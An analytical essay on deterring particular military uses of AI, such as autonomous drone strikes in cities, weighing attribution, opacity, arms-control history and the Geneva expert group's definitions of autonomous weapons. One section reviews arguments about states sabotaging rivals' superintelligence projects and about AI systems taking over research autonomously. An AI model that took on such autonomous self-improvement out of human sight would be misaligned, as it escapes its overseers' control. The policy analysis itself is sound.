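# Deterring specific military uses of AI, and the problem of identifying violations

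## Deterrence and military AI: the concepts needed

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Strategists developed most of the theory for nuclear weapons, and governments have since tried to apply it to cyberattacks, among other things, and now to particular military uses of artificial intelligence. Suppose state A threatens to respond if state B uses autonomous drones, which select their own targets without a human decision, in populated areas. Months later, one of B's drones hits a market in a besieged city. B's high command may have ordered an autonomous attack. Or a unit may have moved in from open country without switching off the autonomous mode, the drone's software may have mistaken a delivery van for an armoured vehicle, or jamming may have cut the radio link just as an operator tried to call off the strike. The wreckage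 may look the same in every case, but A still has to work out whether B did what it was warned not to do and whether to carry out the threat. Deterrence can also fail much earlier, if A picks a use that B will never give up, defines the prohibited use so loosely that B can dispute what it covers, or threatens something B does not mind. If A punishes an accident or lets a deliberate attack pass, it weakens its next warning.

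### Deterrence and compellence

Threats meant to prevent an act work differently from threats meant to stop one already under way. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for threats that aim to make an opponent do something, and argued that deterrence and compellence differ in timing and initiative. A state that wants to deter makes its preparations, such as laying a minefield, and then waits, leaving the first move to the opponent. A state that wants to compel has to act first, set a deadline, and be able to stop when the opponent gives way. It also has to specify how much is enough, because "Go back" leaves open how far, while "Stop where you are" does not.

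A's warning is deterrence only while B has not flown such drones over cities. Once B flies them every night, the same warning becomes a demand that B change its practice. Schelling observed that a threat against something already under way is much like compellence. A would have to start penalizing B and continue until B stopped. Because a software setting can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon, A may not know whether it is trying to prevent a practice or end one.

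### Four ways to change the calculation

In 1959, Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens harm after the act. To deter B from attacking a city with drones, A might threaten to cut off B's supply of imported chips or to bomb the bases that launch the drones. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by putting air defences around the city. In Gary Schaub's (2009) account, the target compares the expected value of defying with that of complying. Denial reduces what the target expects to gain by defying, and punishment increases what it expects to lose.

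A few symbols help to show where the AI case gets difficult. Let *b* be what B gains if an autonomous attack succeeds, and *q* the chance that it does. Let *s* be the value to B of its best permitted alternative, such as drones whose operators confirm every target. Let *c* be the cost that A threatens, *r* the chance that A imposes it after a violation, and *f* the chance that A imposes it although B complied. B holds back if

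*qb* − *rc* < *s* − *fc*, or equivalently *qb* < *s* + (*r* − *f*)*c*.

Denial lowers *q* and punishment raises *c*, but punishment counts only in proportion to *r* − *f*, the difference that B's own conduct makes to its chance of being punished. As an invented example, if B expects punishment with probability 0.8 when it violates the line and 0.1 when it does not, the punishment counts for 0.7 of its severity. If A is poor at telling an ordered strike from a malfunction, those probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.3. The punishment would then count for 0.2 of its severity, and A would have to make it three and a half times as severe to get the same effect.

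Most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment, since an opponent can see defences in place but has to guess whether anyone is willing to punish it. But denial has a drawback specific to this case, because jamming, an obvious defence against drones, may cause a drone to hit an unintended target.

Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) adds two more mechanisms, entanglement and norms, though Nye concedes that purists would not call them deterrence. States are entangled when they depend on each other enough that a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what the sale would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Norms deter because breaking them damages a reputation.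 In the 1950s the US military treated small nuclear weapons, including a recoilless gun with a payload of under 80 pounds, as ordinary equipment. After seventy years without nuclear use, a leader who considered firing one would have to weigh the loss of standing that would follow even if no enemy threatened it.

The mechanisms differ in how much evidence they require. Air defences can stop a drone whoever sent it, and an attacker that damages its own trade bears the loss even if nobody identifies it. Punishment requires attribution, or establishing who was responsible, and Nye notes that norms require some attribution too. Neither of the mechanisms he adds, entanglement and norms, gives A much help on its own. If B exports grain through the besieged city's port, it has a reason not to wreck the port by any means, but no particular reason to avoid autonomous drones. A norm could single out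 such drones, but the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* found no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping sets of non-binding principles.

### What a deterrent threat needs

Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes four requirements for deterrence from Schelling. The opponent must understand the demand, value what the threat would harm, believe the threat, and believe that it will be spared if it complies. A's warning could fail on any of these.

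The first difficulty is that the two sides may understand the demand differently. A forbids drones that choose targets without a human decision, but B's commanders may sincerely believe that an officer makes that decision by drawing a box on a map and releasing twenty drones into it. Lonergan points out that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means. Vagueness has weakened deterrence before. The United States did not make clear in advance that it would fight for South Korea in 1950 or for Kuwait in 1990, and both attackers convinced themselves that they could win quickly without provoking a decisive American response.

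On the choice of penalty, Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that a coercing state needs to know what its adversary treasures and what scares him. If A freezes the foreign bank accounts of B's ministers, for example, it will not hurt them if they keep their money at home. Schelling also remarked, about drivers contesting a crossroads, that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. His point also fits drones. Because a drone cannot be frightened, A's threat has to reach the people who write the rules of engagement, choose the software's settings and send the unit forward.

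Credibility is harder. Hardly anyone doubts that a country will defend its own territory, and Schelling was mostly concerned with threats that lack this advantage. If the city lies in a third country, B may well doubt that A would risk a war over one drone strike. A bigger threat does not necessarily help. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that if a nuclear missile fired from Cuba struck any country in the Americas, the United States would treat it as a Soviet attack on itself and retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. Schelling found this not entirely incredible, though it implied a reaction that a government would be more likely to take on impulse than after reflection. He also imagined the opposite speech, in which Kennedy promised not to start an all-out war over a single explosion that Soviet leaders might not have fully premeditated, and he doubted that this would have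 removed the danger. A faces a smaller version of the same problem. A threat to punish every autonomous strike, whatever its cause, sounds firm, but B will suspect that A would reconsider as soon as there was evidence of a software fault.

The last concept is assurance, a credible promise not to punish the other side if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "and if you stop I won't". Schelling describes threatening one of his children with his anger, and another child pointing out that he was already angry. B could also face punishment whether or not it complies. Suppose it keeps an operator in charge of every strike over the city, at some military disadvantage. An operator makes a mistake that kills people, and A announces sanctions for a forbidden autonomous attack. B then has little reason to keep using operators.

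### General, immediate and tailored deterrence

Patrick Morgan, in *Deterrence: A Conceptual Analysis* (1977), distinguished general deterrence, the standing effort to prevent unwanted acts outside any crisis, from immediate deterrence, the urgent attempt to prevent a particular attack that looks imminent. A's published warning is general deterrence. If satellite pictures then show B's drone units setting up on the edge of a city, a private message from A to B's defence minister that evening is immediate deterrence.

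The older literature mostly found general deterrence easier than deterrence in a crisis. For long periods a rival is not tempted to attack, but by the time of a crisis its leaders may be too committed to back down. Lonergan, who thinks particular uses of military AI are easier to deter than its development, suspects that the reverse may be true for new technologies. She draws an analogy with cyberspace, where great powers have failed to deter hostile hacking in general but have done better against specific attacks in specific contexts. This is only an analogy, and even the cyber record is hard to interpret. Nye describes a warning that the United States reportedly sent Russia over a hotline eight days before the American election of November 2016. Russian hacking seemed to slow down, and the Obama administration counted this as a success. Critics replied that the Russians had already got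 most of what they wanted.

Whichever kind A attempts, it has to aim the threat at somebody. Sarah Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, defines tailoring as adapting a deterrence strategy to how a given opponent makes decisions and to the context of the confrontation, including how and when to communicate the threat. She contrasts it with "assured destruction", the standard that Robert McNamara set as US defence secretary in the 1960s. McNamara wanted the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, on the theory that this threat would deter any rational opponent. Faris's counterexample is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Soviet and Cuban leaders shared an ideology but disagreed about whether it was reasonable to use nuclear weapons against the United States. She also uses the crisis to illustrate mirror imaging, the habit of expecting an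 opponent to calculate as one would oneself. The CIA's director, John McCone, complained that analysts had been so sure Moscow would avoid a confrontation that they tended to dismiss the evidence of missiles in Cuba.

Faris accepts that some opponents are too opaque for threats to be tailored closely to them. Opponents are also seldom unified. In Nye's example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of acceptable risk. Similarly, a threat of sanctions might alarm B's diplomats but not its drone commanders.

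### Where AI enters military work

AI is a technology that other capabilities draw on, rather than a weapon in itself, and Lonergan likens it to electricity. Lonergan sorts its present and near-term military applications into intelligence, decision support, weapons and cyber operations. For each application, A mainly needs to know how much a person still does.

Intelligence analysts use software to sift through more material than people could read or watch themselves. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to recognise and classify possible targets in huge volumes of battlefield data, using neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. Analysts then judge what the results mean. A decision-support system goes further and proposes a target or a course of action, which a human approves or rejects. The Belfer Center study group cites Israel's Lavender and Gospel,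 which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. An officer who accepts every proposal within seconds still formally makes the decision, so how well human approval works as a check depends on how much time the officer has and whether he or she can examine the grounds for the proposal.

The human role varies most in weapons. Soldiers and engineers describe a person as "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision; a person chooses only when and where to release it. It is debatable whether a supervisor's power to veto an attack counts as a human decision. There is pressure to reduce human involvement, since armed forces are developing ways for one operator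 to direct many drones at once, and someone directing fifty drones can hardly study each target.

Lonergan puts nuclear forces and their command systems under the same heading. The key human decision there is whether to use the weapons. Software might supply warnings and assessments to the people making that decision, or a government might delegate part of the decision to software. Lonergan thinks such delegation could ruin assurance, because an opponent could no longer be confident that anyone was able to call off the response. In cyber operations, AI can help attackers find weaknesses in a network, break in, avoid detection and deliver malicious code, or help defenders with the corresponding tasks. A person chooses the network and sets the limits, but may learn the details only afterwards.

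A's warning covers only weapons, but military applications of AI use one another's outputs. The drone over the market may have been searching for a vehicle that a decision-support system had recommended as a target because of an error in the analysis of last week's video.

### Two kinds of opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing why a system acted as it did, and Lonergan distinguishes a technical form from a proprietary one. Technical opacity comes from the model itself, because a large neural network computes its output from as many as billions of numerical parameters, and even the engineers who built it have trouble reconstructing how it reached a result. Suppose investigators recover the log of the market strike and find that the drone's image classifier gave the delivery van a score of 0.93 for "armoured vehicle". They can run the same picture again and get the same score, or alter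 the picture and see how the score changes, but they cannot simply read off from the parameters whether the roof rack, the dust or the angle of the shadow produced it.

Proprietary opacity comes from ownership, and it would remain even if neural networks were easy to interpret. The company that made the classifier may treat its parameters and training data as trade secrets. Smaller states can now license commercial models for military use, as the Belfer Center study group notes, so B's army might be unable to open the software to inspectors even if it wanted to. Published models help only partly, because according to Lonergan even models that developers call open are not completely transparent about their training data, parameters and code. Military secrecy is a further obstacle, because an enemy who knew how B's drones recognise a vehicle could learn to fool them. B therefore has a reason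 to refuse an inspection whether or not it ordered the strike.

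## Choosing a use that can be deterred

B will keep most of its military software secret, so A cannot police everything B does with AI and has to decide what to forbid. A could try to stop B from developing autonomous drones at all, or it could tolerate the drones and forbid one way of using them. Lonergan thinks threats are more likely to deter particular uses than development. The best-known opposing view is that states can deter development too, by threatening to sabotage it.

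### Why development is hard to deter

A threat meant to deter development has to describe something that does not exist yet. In 1962 Kennedy could point to photographs of the missiles he wanted removed. Lonergan doubts that a government could do the same for a superintelligent system, because it could hardly imagine the system's characteristics, let alone name reliable signs that a rival was close to having one. The rival also could not tell which step would bring the punishment.

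If every government believes that such a system would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may also be no threat severe enough to deter any of them. In the notation introduced earlier, *b*, the gain from success, becomes so large that no penalty that A could credibly threaten would outweigh it. Lonergan also questions the assumptions that development is all or nothing, so that outsiders can see when a rival has crossed the threshold, and that armed forces will make effective use of whatever engineers build. She allows that a state might still influence a rival by threatening its power supply, data centres or access to advanced chips.

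Forbidding a use avoids much of this. A can describe a drone strike made without a human decision, because the technology exists. B can comply by giving up one way of fighting in one kind of place, while keeping its drones and its engineers. Lonergan claims only that deterring specific uses is "more conceivable", and she expects opacity to make it hard to define a deliberate violation.

Lonergan suggests that general deterrence may be harder than immediate deterrence in this field, the reverse of the usual ranking, because AI is so widespread. Armies and civilian firms use it for so many purposes that a standing threat against unwanted military AI would have to cover far too much, whereas in a crisis A could name one drone unit and one city. But a threat can be narrow without being made in a crisis. A's published warning is general deterrence, and it concerns a single practice. Her reasoning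 therefore supports narrow threats better than it supports waiting for a crisis. Waiting is also risky with drones, because a unit that can turn on the autonomous mode in a minute may do so before any message from A reaches its commanders.

### The case for deterring development by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can and will deter the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

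On this argument, the high stakes that Lonergan counts as an obstacle are a reason for confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. No promise of peaceful intentions would reassure its rivals, so they would have a powerful motive to stop the project. They would also have the means, because frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. A state could harden its projects, but that would take time and effort it needs for the race.

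In Snyder's terms this is mostly denial, which gives it an advantage over A's threat against B. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if that state could never prove who was responsible. But states have to see each other's projects well enough to know when to act, share some idea of which projects are intolerable, and be able to sabotage one without starting a war. Critics have attacked the proposal on each point.

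AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than the leading American ones, and senior US officials said they were surprised. As a result, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and sabotage it needlessly, or it might miss a powerful new model architecture and respond too late. Watching a project closely also takes espionage, which a rival can use to steal as well as to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals, and that measures such as AI-assisted inspections of data centres would improve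 it. This is a fair defence of the policy, but deterrence would still depend on reliable information.

Hendrycks and Khoja name one threshold, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, objects that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, and that better transparency would let states agree on earlier thresholds. They also argue that a threshold can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, although that alone does not prove that the warnings worked. They concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI", or artificial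 general intelligence, would not shape a rival's expectations. Recursion is clearer than that, but it may have no visible start, because AI systems can take over a laboratory's research gradually. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside when the research no longer depended on humans. Lonergan has a similar doubt about thresholds.

The danger of escalation comes partly from poor visibility. A government that suspects its rival is close, and expects the rival to strike if it suspects the same, has a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss in advance a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It is hard to predict how a government would react to losing a data centre. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of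 Los Alamos National Laboratory say that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and ask whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets in wartime.

The most fundamental objection is that a state would lose little by defying the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its programme gives up about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, and a state that carries on might succeed. The objection weakens if sabotage also destroys things that a compliant state would keep, such as data centres that run ordinary services. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly respond differently, arguing that even a state determined to race would have to spend resources on protection, and that threats tied to especially risky methods would push it towards safer ones.

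That reply partly concedes the point, because a threat that steers a rival away from fully automated research, while tolerating other AI development, is already a threat against a particular practice. Others at RAND, the American policy research organisation, would rely less on threats against a rival's progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt.

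Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, their mechanism is of little use to A. Software that recognises vehicles from a drone has to be small enough to run on the drone, and B does not need a giant data centre to train it, so A would have few conspicuous targets to sabotage. Bombing a laboratory would also look disproportionate as a response to a drone that can tell a van from a tank, though it might not as a response to a bid for world domination.

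### What the history of arms control adds

Arms control differs from deterrence in that the parties accept limits on themselves as well. But they also have to decide what to limit and how to detect cheating, and they were doing so long before military AI became a concern.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves, to find out why some lend themselves to agreements. It rates each on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military from its civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. When outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, they need intrusive inspections, but if the technology is widely used, those inspections reveal too many other secrets. The paper places technologies with both problems in a "dead zone", including cyber weapons, modern drones, motor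 vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe's most convincing evidence comes from technologies that changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and looked quite different from space launchers. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. With satellites, peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite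 to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite systems. Three rounds of talks failed. Other scholars blame the end of détente, but Vaynman and Volpe note that the talks had stalled over verification well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) reaches a similar view of foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. An army could turn a customer-service model to intelligence analysis, and computing power bought for climate research could run military simulations. Threats aimed at such models or computing power would therefore hit civilian work too. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, and accept that they can then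 respond only after the damage. This supports Lonergan's preference for specific uses. It does not settle A's problem, however, because Vaynman and Volpe measure how well outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, while A already knows the drone over the market is military and has to tell which of two military uses it is being put to.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, give evidence against rules on particular uses. They compared historical attempts at arms control, from papal decrees against the crossbow to modern treaties, and concluded that success depends on desirability and feasibility. An agreement is desirable if states find a weapon more horrible than useful, and usefulness matters most. It is feasible if the line is clear, states can comply and check on each other, and few states need to take part. Complete bans, such as those on poison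 gas and blinding lasers, mostly did better than rules that forbade a weapon only in some circumstances. In the early twentieth century, for example, states tried to limit what submarines and bombers could attack. They held back at first, but went on to attack the prohibited targets in wartime.

A's warning looks like those failed rules, because it allows autonomous drones in open country but forbids them in a city. The obvious remedy is a complete ban, but that is not available for AI as a whole. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, though they think states may be able to limit specific military applications. This suggests that a state would do better to deter an application it can forbid everywhere, or at least in a setting whose boundary commanders can recognise while they are fighting, such as a coastline rather than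 the outskirts of a city.

The same history suggests why states observe limits in war. Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of reprisal matters a great deal and legal status matters little. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could answer in kind. Hitler at first refrained from ordering attacks on British cities because he feared the same in return. That restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake at night and Britain retaliated. An accident can therefore end a limit that both sides had reasons to keep, and this is a particular worry with weapons whose errors look deliberate.

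### Five tests for a deterrable use

Under the earlier condition, B holds back if *qb* < *s* + (*r* − *f*)*c*, where *s* is the value of its best permitted alternative, *c* is the penalty, and *r* and *f* are the chances that B is punished after violating and after complying. This condition and the historical record give five tests for any use that A might forbid.

The benefit to B of the forbidden use depends on how much better it is than B's alternatives. Armies give up little under the ban on blinding lasers, because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Instead of an autonomous drone, B could use one whose operator confirms the target, which may serve nearly as well while the radio link works. If A protects the city by jamming that link, the alternative loses most of its value and the forbidden use becomes more tempting.

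Harm to others affects A's side of the calculation. A government will more readily accept the burden of responding, and find allies to join it, if the use kills many civilians or could set off a wider war. Great harm therefore tends to raise *r*, and a penalty that several states impose together also raises *c*.

Separability is how easily B can give up the forbidden use without giving up others that A tolerates. If the forbidden and tolerated uses depend on the same equipment and crews, B has to sacrifice useful things to be sure of complying, which lowers *s*. A will also confuse the two kinds of use more often, which raises *f*.

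Observability determines how far apart *r* and *f* can be. A must be able to see the feature that makes the use forbidden, and seeing the damage may not be enough. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a "smart" bomb can look just like a "dumb" one. They suggest regulating the system behaviour that outsiders can observe, though the owner could quickly change that behaviour with a software update.

Finally, A needs a proportionate response that hurts B enough to matter and that A would still be willing to carry out after a violation. A larger penalty raises *c*, but one out of proportion to the offence lowers *r*.

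### Five uses compared

The ratings below come from applying these tests to five possible uses, and run from the most to the least promising for a deterrent threat. They are judgements based on general works on deterrence and arms control, and an expert on any one use could reasonably move it up or down a place or two.

| Use | Gain over the permitted alternative | Harm to others | Separable from tolerated uses? | Observable? | Proportionate response? | Prospect |
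|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vessels in a maritime standoff | Modest | Moderate, mainly through escalation | Yes, if the line concerns manoeuvres | Largely | Yes: block, escort or seize the vessel | Best |
| AI-run cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Low in peacetime, high in war | High | The attack is; AI's part in it is not | Damage yes, AI's role hardly | Yes: sanctions or a limited counterattack | Fair, if the line covers any such attack |
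| Autonomous attack on people | High, especially under jamming | High | Poorly: the same drone can do both | Strike yes, mode no | Yes: cut off parts or hit launch sites | Uncertain |
| AI authority over nuclear launch | Probably low | Extreme | In principle | Hardly at all | Not after a launch | Restraint plausible, but threats add little |
| Machine-made target lists with nominal review | High | High | Very poorly | Hardly at all | Yes, but hard to justify | Worst |

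Autonomous vessels come first because A can watch what they do. If A tells B to keep its uncrewed ships 500 metres from A's patrol boats, both sides can measure the distance by radar, and neither needs to know which algorithm was steering. Scharre and Lamberth give rules for how autonomous surface vessels behave near other ships as an example of a workable limit. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections because warships looked different from merchant ships. That precedent applies only partly, since an autonomous patrol boat may look much like a crewed one. A can also seize or ram an uncrewed vessel without killing anyone aboard, which makes a limited response easier but could make both sides readier to start a fight. Generous and colleagues raise the same concern about autonomous warfare in general. An analyst who expects uncrewed ships to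 make skirmishes routine would rate this use lower.

Cyberattacks rank second only if the definition of the forbidden use leaves out AI. A power cut harms a hospital in the same way whether a person or an AI chose the path through the network, and A would struggle to prove which it was. If A forbids any attack that shuts down a power grid, it can at least observe the forbidden result. It still has to find out who did it, and Generous and colleagues warn that AI may make sophisticated cyberattacks harder to trace. If A forbids only attacks that AI runs, cyberattacks drop to the bottom of the table.

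Autonomous attack on people, the use A warns against, has mixed ratings. The harm is grave and A has responses it might actually carry out, but B gains a lot and can switch between permitted and forbidden operation by changing a setting. States also dispute what counts as an autonomous weapon. B may deny that the use is especially harmful and claim that its software makes fewer mistakes than tired operators. If B had good evidence for this, A would find it harder to win allies for a response. If the software proved unreliable in cities, B would have less to gain from it and the use would rank higher.

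Nuclear launch is the hardest use to place. It might be the use that states are most likely to avoid, because a government with forces that can survive an attack gains little by handing the decision to software and risks a catastrophe if the software is wrong. States could also ban it completely, and Scharre and Lamberth find complete bans more durable. But they doubt that an adversary could observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control, so *r* and *f* would be nearly equal and a threat of punishment would have almost no effect. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. It might delegate the decision to make retaliation certain, and it would then have a reason to tell its enemies. If it did, A could at least respond before any missile was launched.

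Machine-made target lists come last because permitted and forbidden practice can leave the same record, an officer's approval next to each name. The practice is forbidden when the officer hardly looked at the target before approving it. A rule requiring ten minutes per target would be clear, but A could not tell how long each review took, and B would give up much of the speed for which it bought the software. A leak from B's headquarters could give A that information for a while, but A could hardly plan on one.

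A could improve its position by changing what it asks for. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones might prohibit all small armed drones, however they choose their targets, because outsiders can check a drone's size and weapons more easily than its software. Any small armed drone over the besieged city would then be a violation, so A would not need to know whether an operator had confirmed the strike on the market. But B would lose its operator-controlled drones as well, so *s* would fall and B would have less reason to comply. A would have to make up the difference with a heavier penalty or a concession to B.

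## Defining what counts as a violation

If A forbade all small armed drones over the city, it would be regulating what B flies instead of how B makes decisions. These are different kinds of line. A process line depends on how someone made a decision, such as whether an operator chose the target. A configuration line depends on what a system can do, and an effect line depends on what harm resulted. Whichever kind A draws, B can find acts that defeat its purpose without violating its wording, and the wording will also rule out some innocent acts.

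### Three drafts of A's warning

Any draft has to define "populated area". A could borrow from the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which protects any "concentration of civilians", permanent or temporary, including columns of refugees. That wording protects people wherever they are, but a drone unit may not know that a column has stopped in the next valley. A boundary on a map is easier to follow. If A draws it along the city's ring road, B's commanders can tell when a drone crosses it, but refugees outside the road lose their protection.

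A process line might then read: *B will not attack anything inside the ring road with a drone unless a person has chosen that target.* B could comply by having an operator press a key for each target the software proposes, hundreds of times a shift, without studying any of them. B would violate the rule if an interceptor drone guarding a hospital rammed an incoming attack drone before anyone had time to choose it, though A would hardly want to punish that. Armed forces have used automatic defences of this sort for decades. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) cites the Phalanx, a naval gun that has detected and shot at incoming missiles without an operator's input since 1980.

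For a configuration line, A might write: *Inside the ring road, B will not fly any armed drone that can attack a target no operator has chosen.* B could respond by moving the recognition software to an unarmed scout that sends armed drones the coordinates to fly to. The armed drones could not choose targets themselves, but together with the scout they would do what A wanted to prevent. Yet B would violate the line by flying an armed drone with an autonomous mode home across a suburb inside the ring road, even with that mode switched off and an operator at the controls.

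A line defined by effects need not mention autonomy: *No drone attack by B will kill more than five civilians inside the ring road.* B could still send autonomous drones after single vehicles all night, killing four people at a time. B could also cross the line despite taking the kind of care that A wants to encourage. For example, an operator might watch a lorry for an hour, correctly conclude that it carries ammunition, and hit it in an empty street, but the explosion might bring down a block of flats and kill more than five civilians. If A lowers the limit to zero, B can no longer exploit it, but B also gains nothing by keeping its human operators, because A will punish any civilian death, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

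The process line keeps *s*, the value of B's permitted alternative, fairly high, because B can keep using its operator-controlled drones. But A can rarely see who chose a target, so *r* and *f*, the chances of punishment after violating and after complying, are close together. A configuration line can separate them more, but only if the feature is visible from outside, like a drone's size. It requires B to give up more, though. A could also combine two kinds of line by punishing only strikes that kill civilians and come from a drone able to choose its own targets. Harmless flights would then not count as violations, and neither would the attack on the lorry if the operator had used a drone without the software. A would still have to decide whether accidents count, which is a question of fault standards, and whether wreckage could show what the drone was able to do.

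### What the experts in Geneva wrote

States have been trying to agree on a description of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts does this work in Geneva, and in recent years it has used a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes a September 2025 session at which the chair rewrote its opening section during the week and presented the new version to delegates on Thursday.

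Much of the argument was about the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use "select and engage" in their definitions of an autonomous weapon. Some of the Geneva drafts added "identify". According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the group dropped that word in May 2025 and restored it in December. Delegates also debated whether to join the verbs with "and" or "or".

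Whether a definition joins "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and" or "or" affects how easily a state can escape it. If a weapon must do all three without a human, state B could have an analyst approve a picture of a typical armoured vehicle and claim that a person had done the identifying. With "or", the definition could cover a missile that steers itself to a target its pilot chose, because the missile engages the target without a human. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025 version) joined the three verbs with "and" but blocked B's claim with a separate clause, which kept a weapon within the description even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets.

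The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results and without the operator intervening. Before the adoption, the chair read some understandings into the record, which are preserved in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The word "capable" applies to everything after it, and what engineers designed the system to do does not matter. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

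The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons shows why that is useful. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so armies can argue that it excludes white phosphorus shells designed to make smoke, even if those shells burn people. Under paragraph 25, B could not make a similar argument that it had built its drones for operator control and added the autonomous mode as a backup.

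But a definition based on capability describes a weapon's configuration, so B's drone meets it even with the autonomous mode switched off. Diplomats need such a definition to decide which weapons their rules should cover, whereas A needs to know whether B broke a rule on a particular night. If A forbids B to use weapons that fit paragraph 25 anywhere in the city, that is the configuration line from the previous pages, with the same drawback for B.

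The limits on use in the December draft come closer to what A needs. Under them, states would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system may carry out autonomously, and keep its operation within a defined perimeter. A commander could write such limits into an order. However, the draft gives no numbers, and it introduces these measures with "should". Two armies could also do quite different things and each sincerely claim to meet its standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

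Another of the chair's clarifications applies to the officer who draws a box on a map. The report distinguishes a category of targets from a "specific group of targets" chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. If B's officer releases drones to destroy any armoured vehicle in a district, the drones are still selecting their targets. But if the officer has found a column of six vehicles by the river and sends six drones against it, a person has made the selection. This distinction handles the officer's case better than A's original warning did, but it no longer does so once the column scatters into traffic and a delivery van is where one of the six vehicles had been.

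The wording about components "operating together" also covers the scout and its armed partners, but it may be too broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this limited the description to parts meaningfully linked to the weapon, while the new wording could include any sensor or computer capable of contributing to an attack. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, A could treat B's scout as part of the weapon, but B could reasonably ask whether its traffic cameras also counted.

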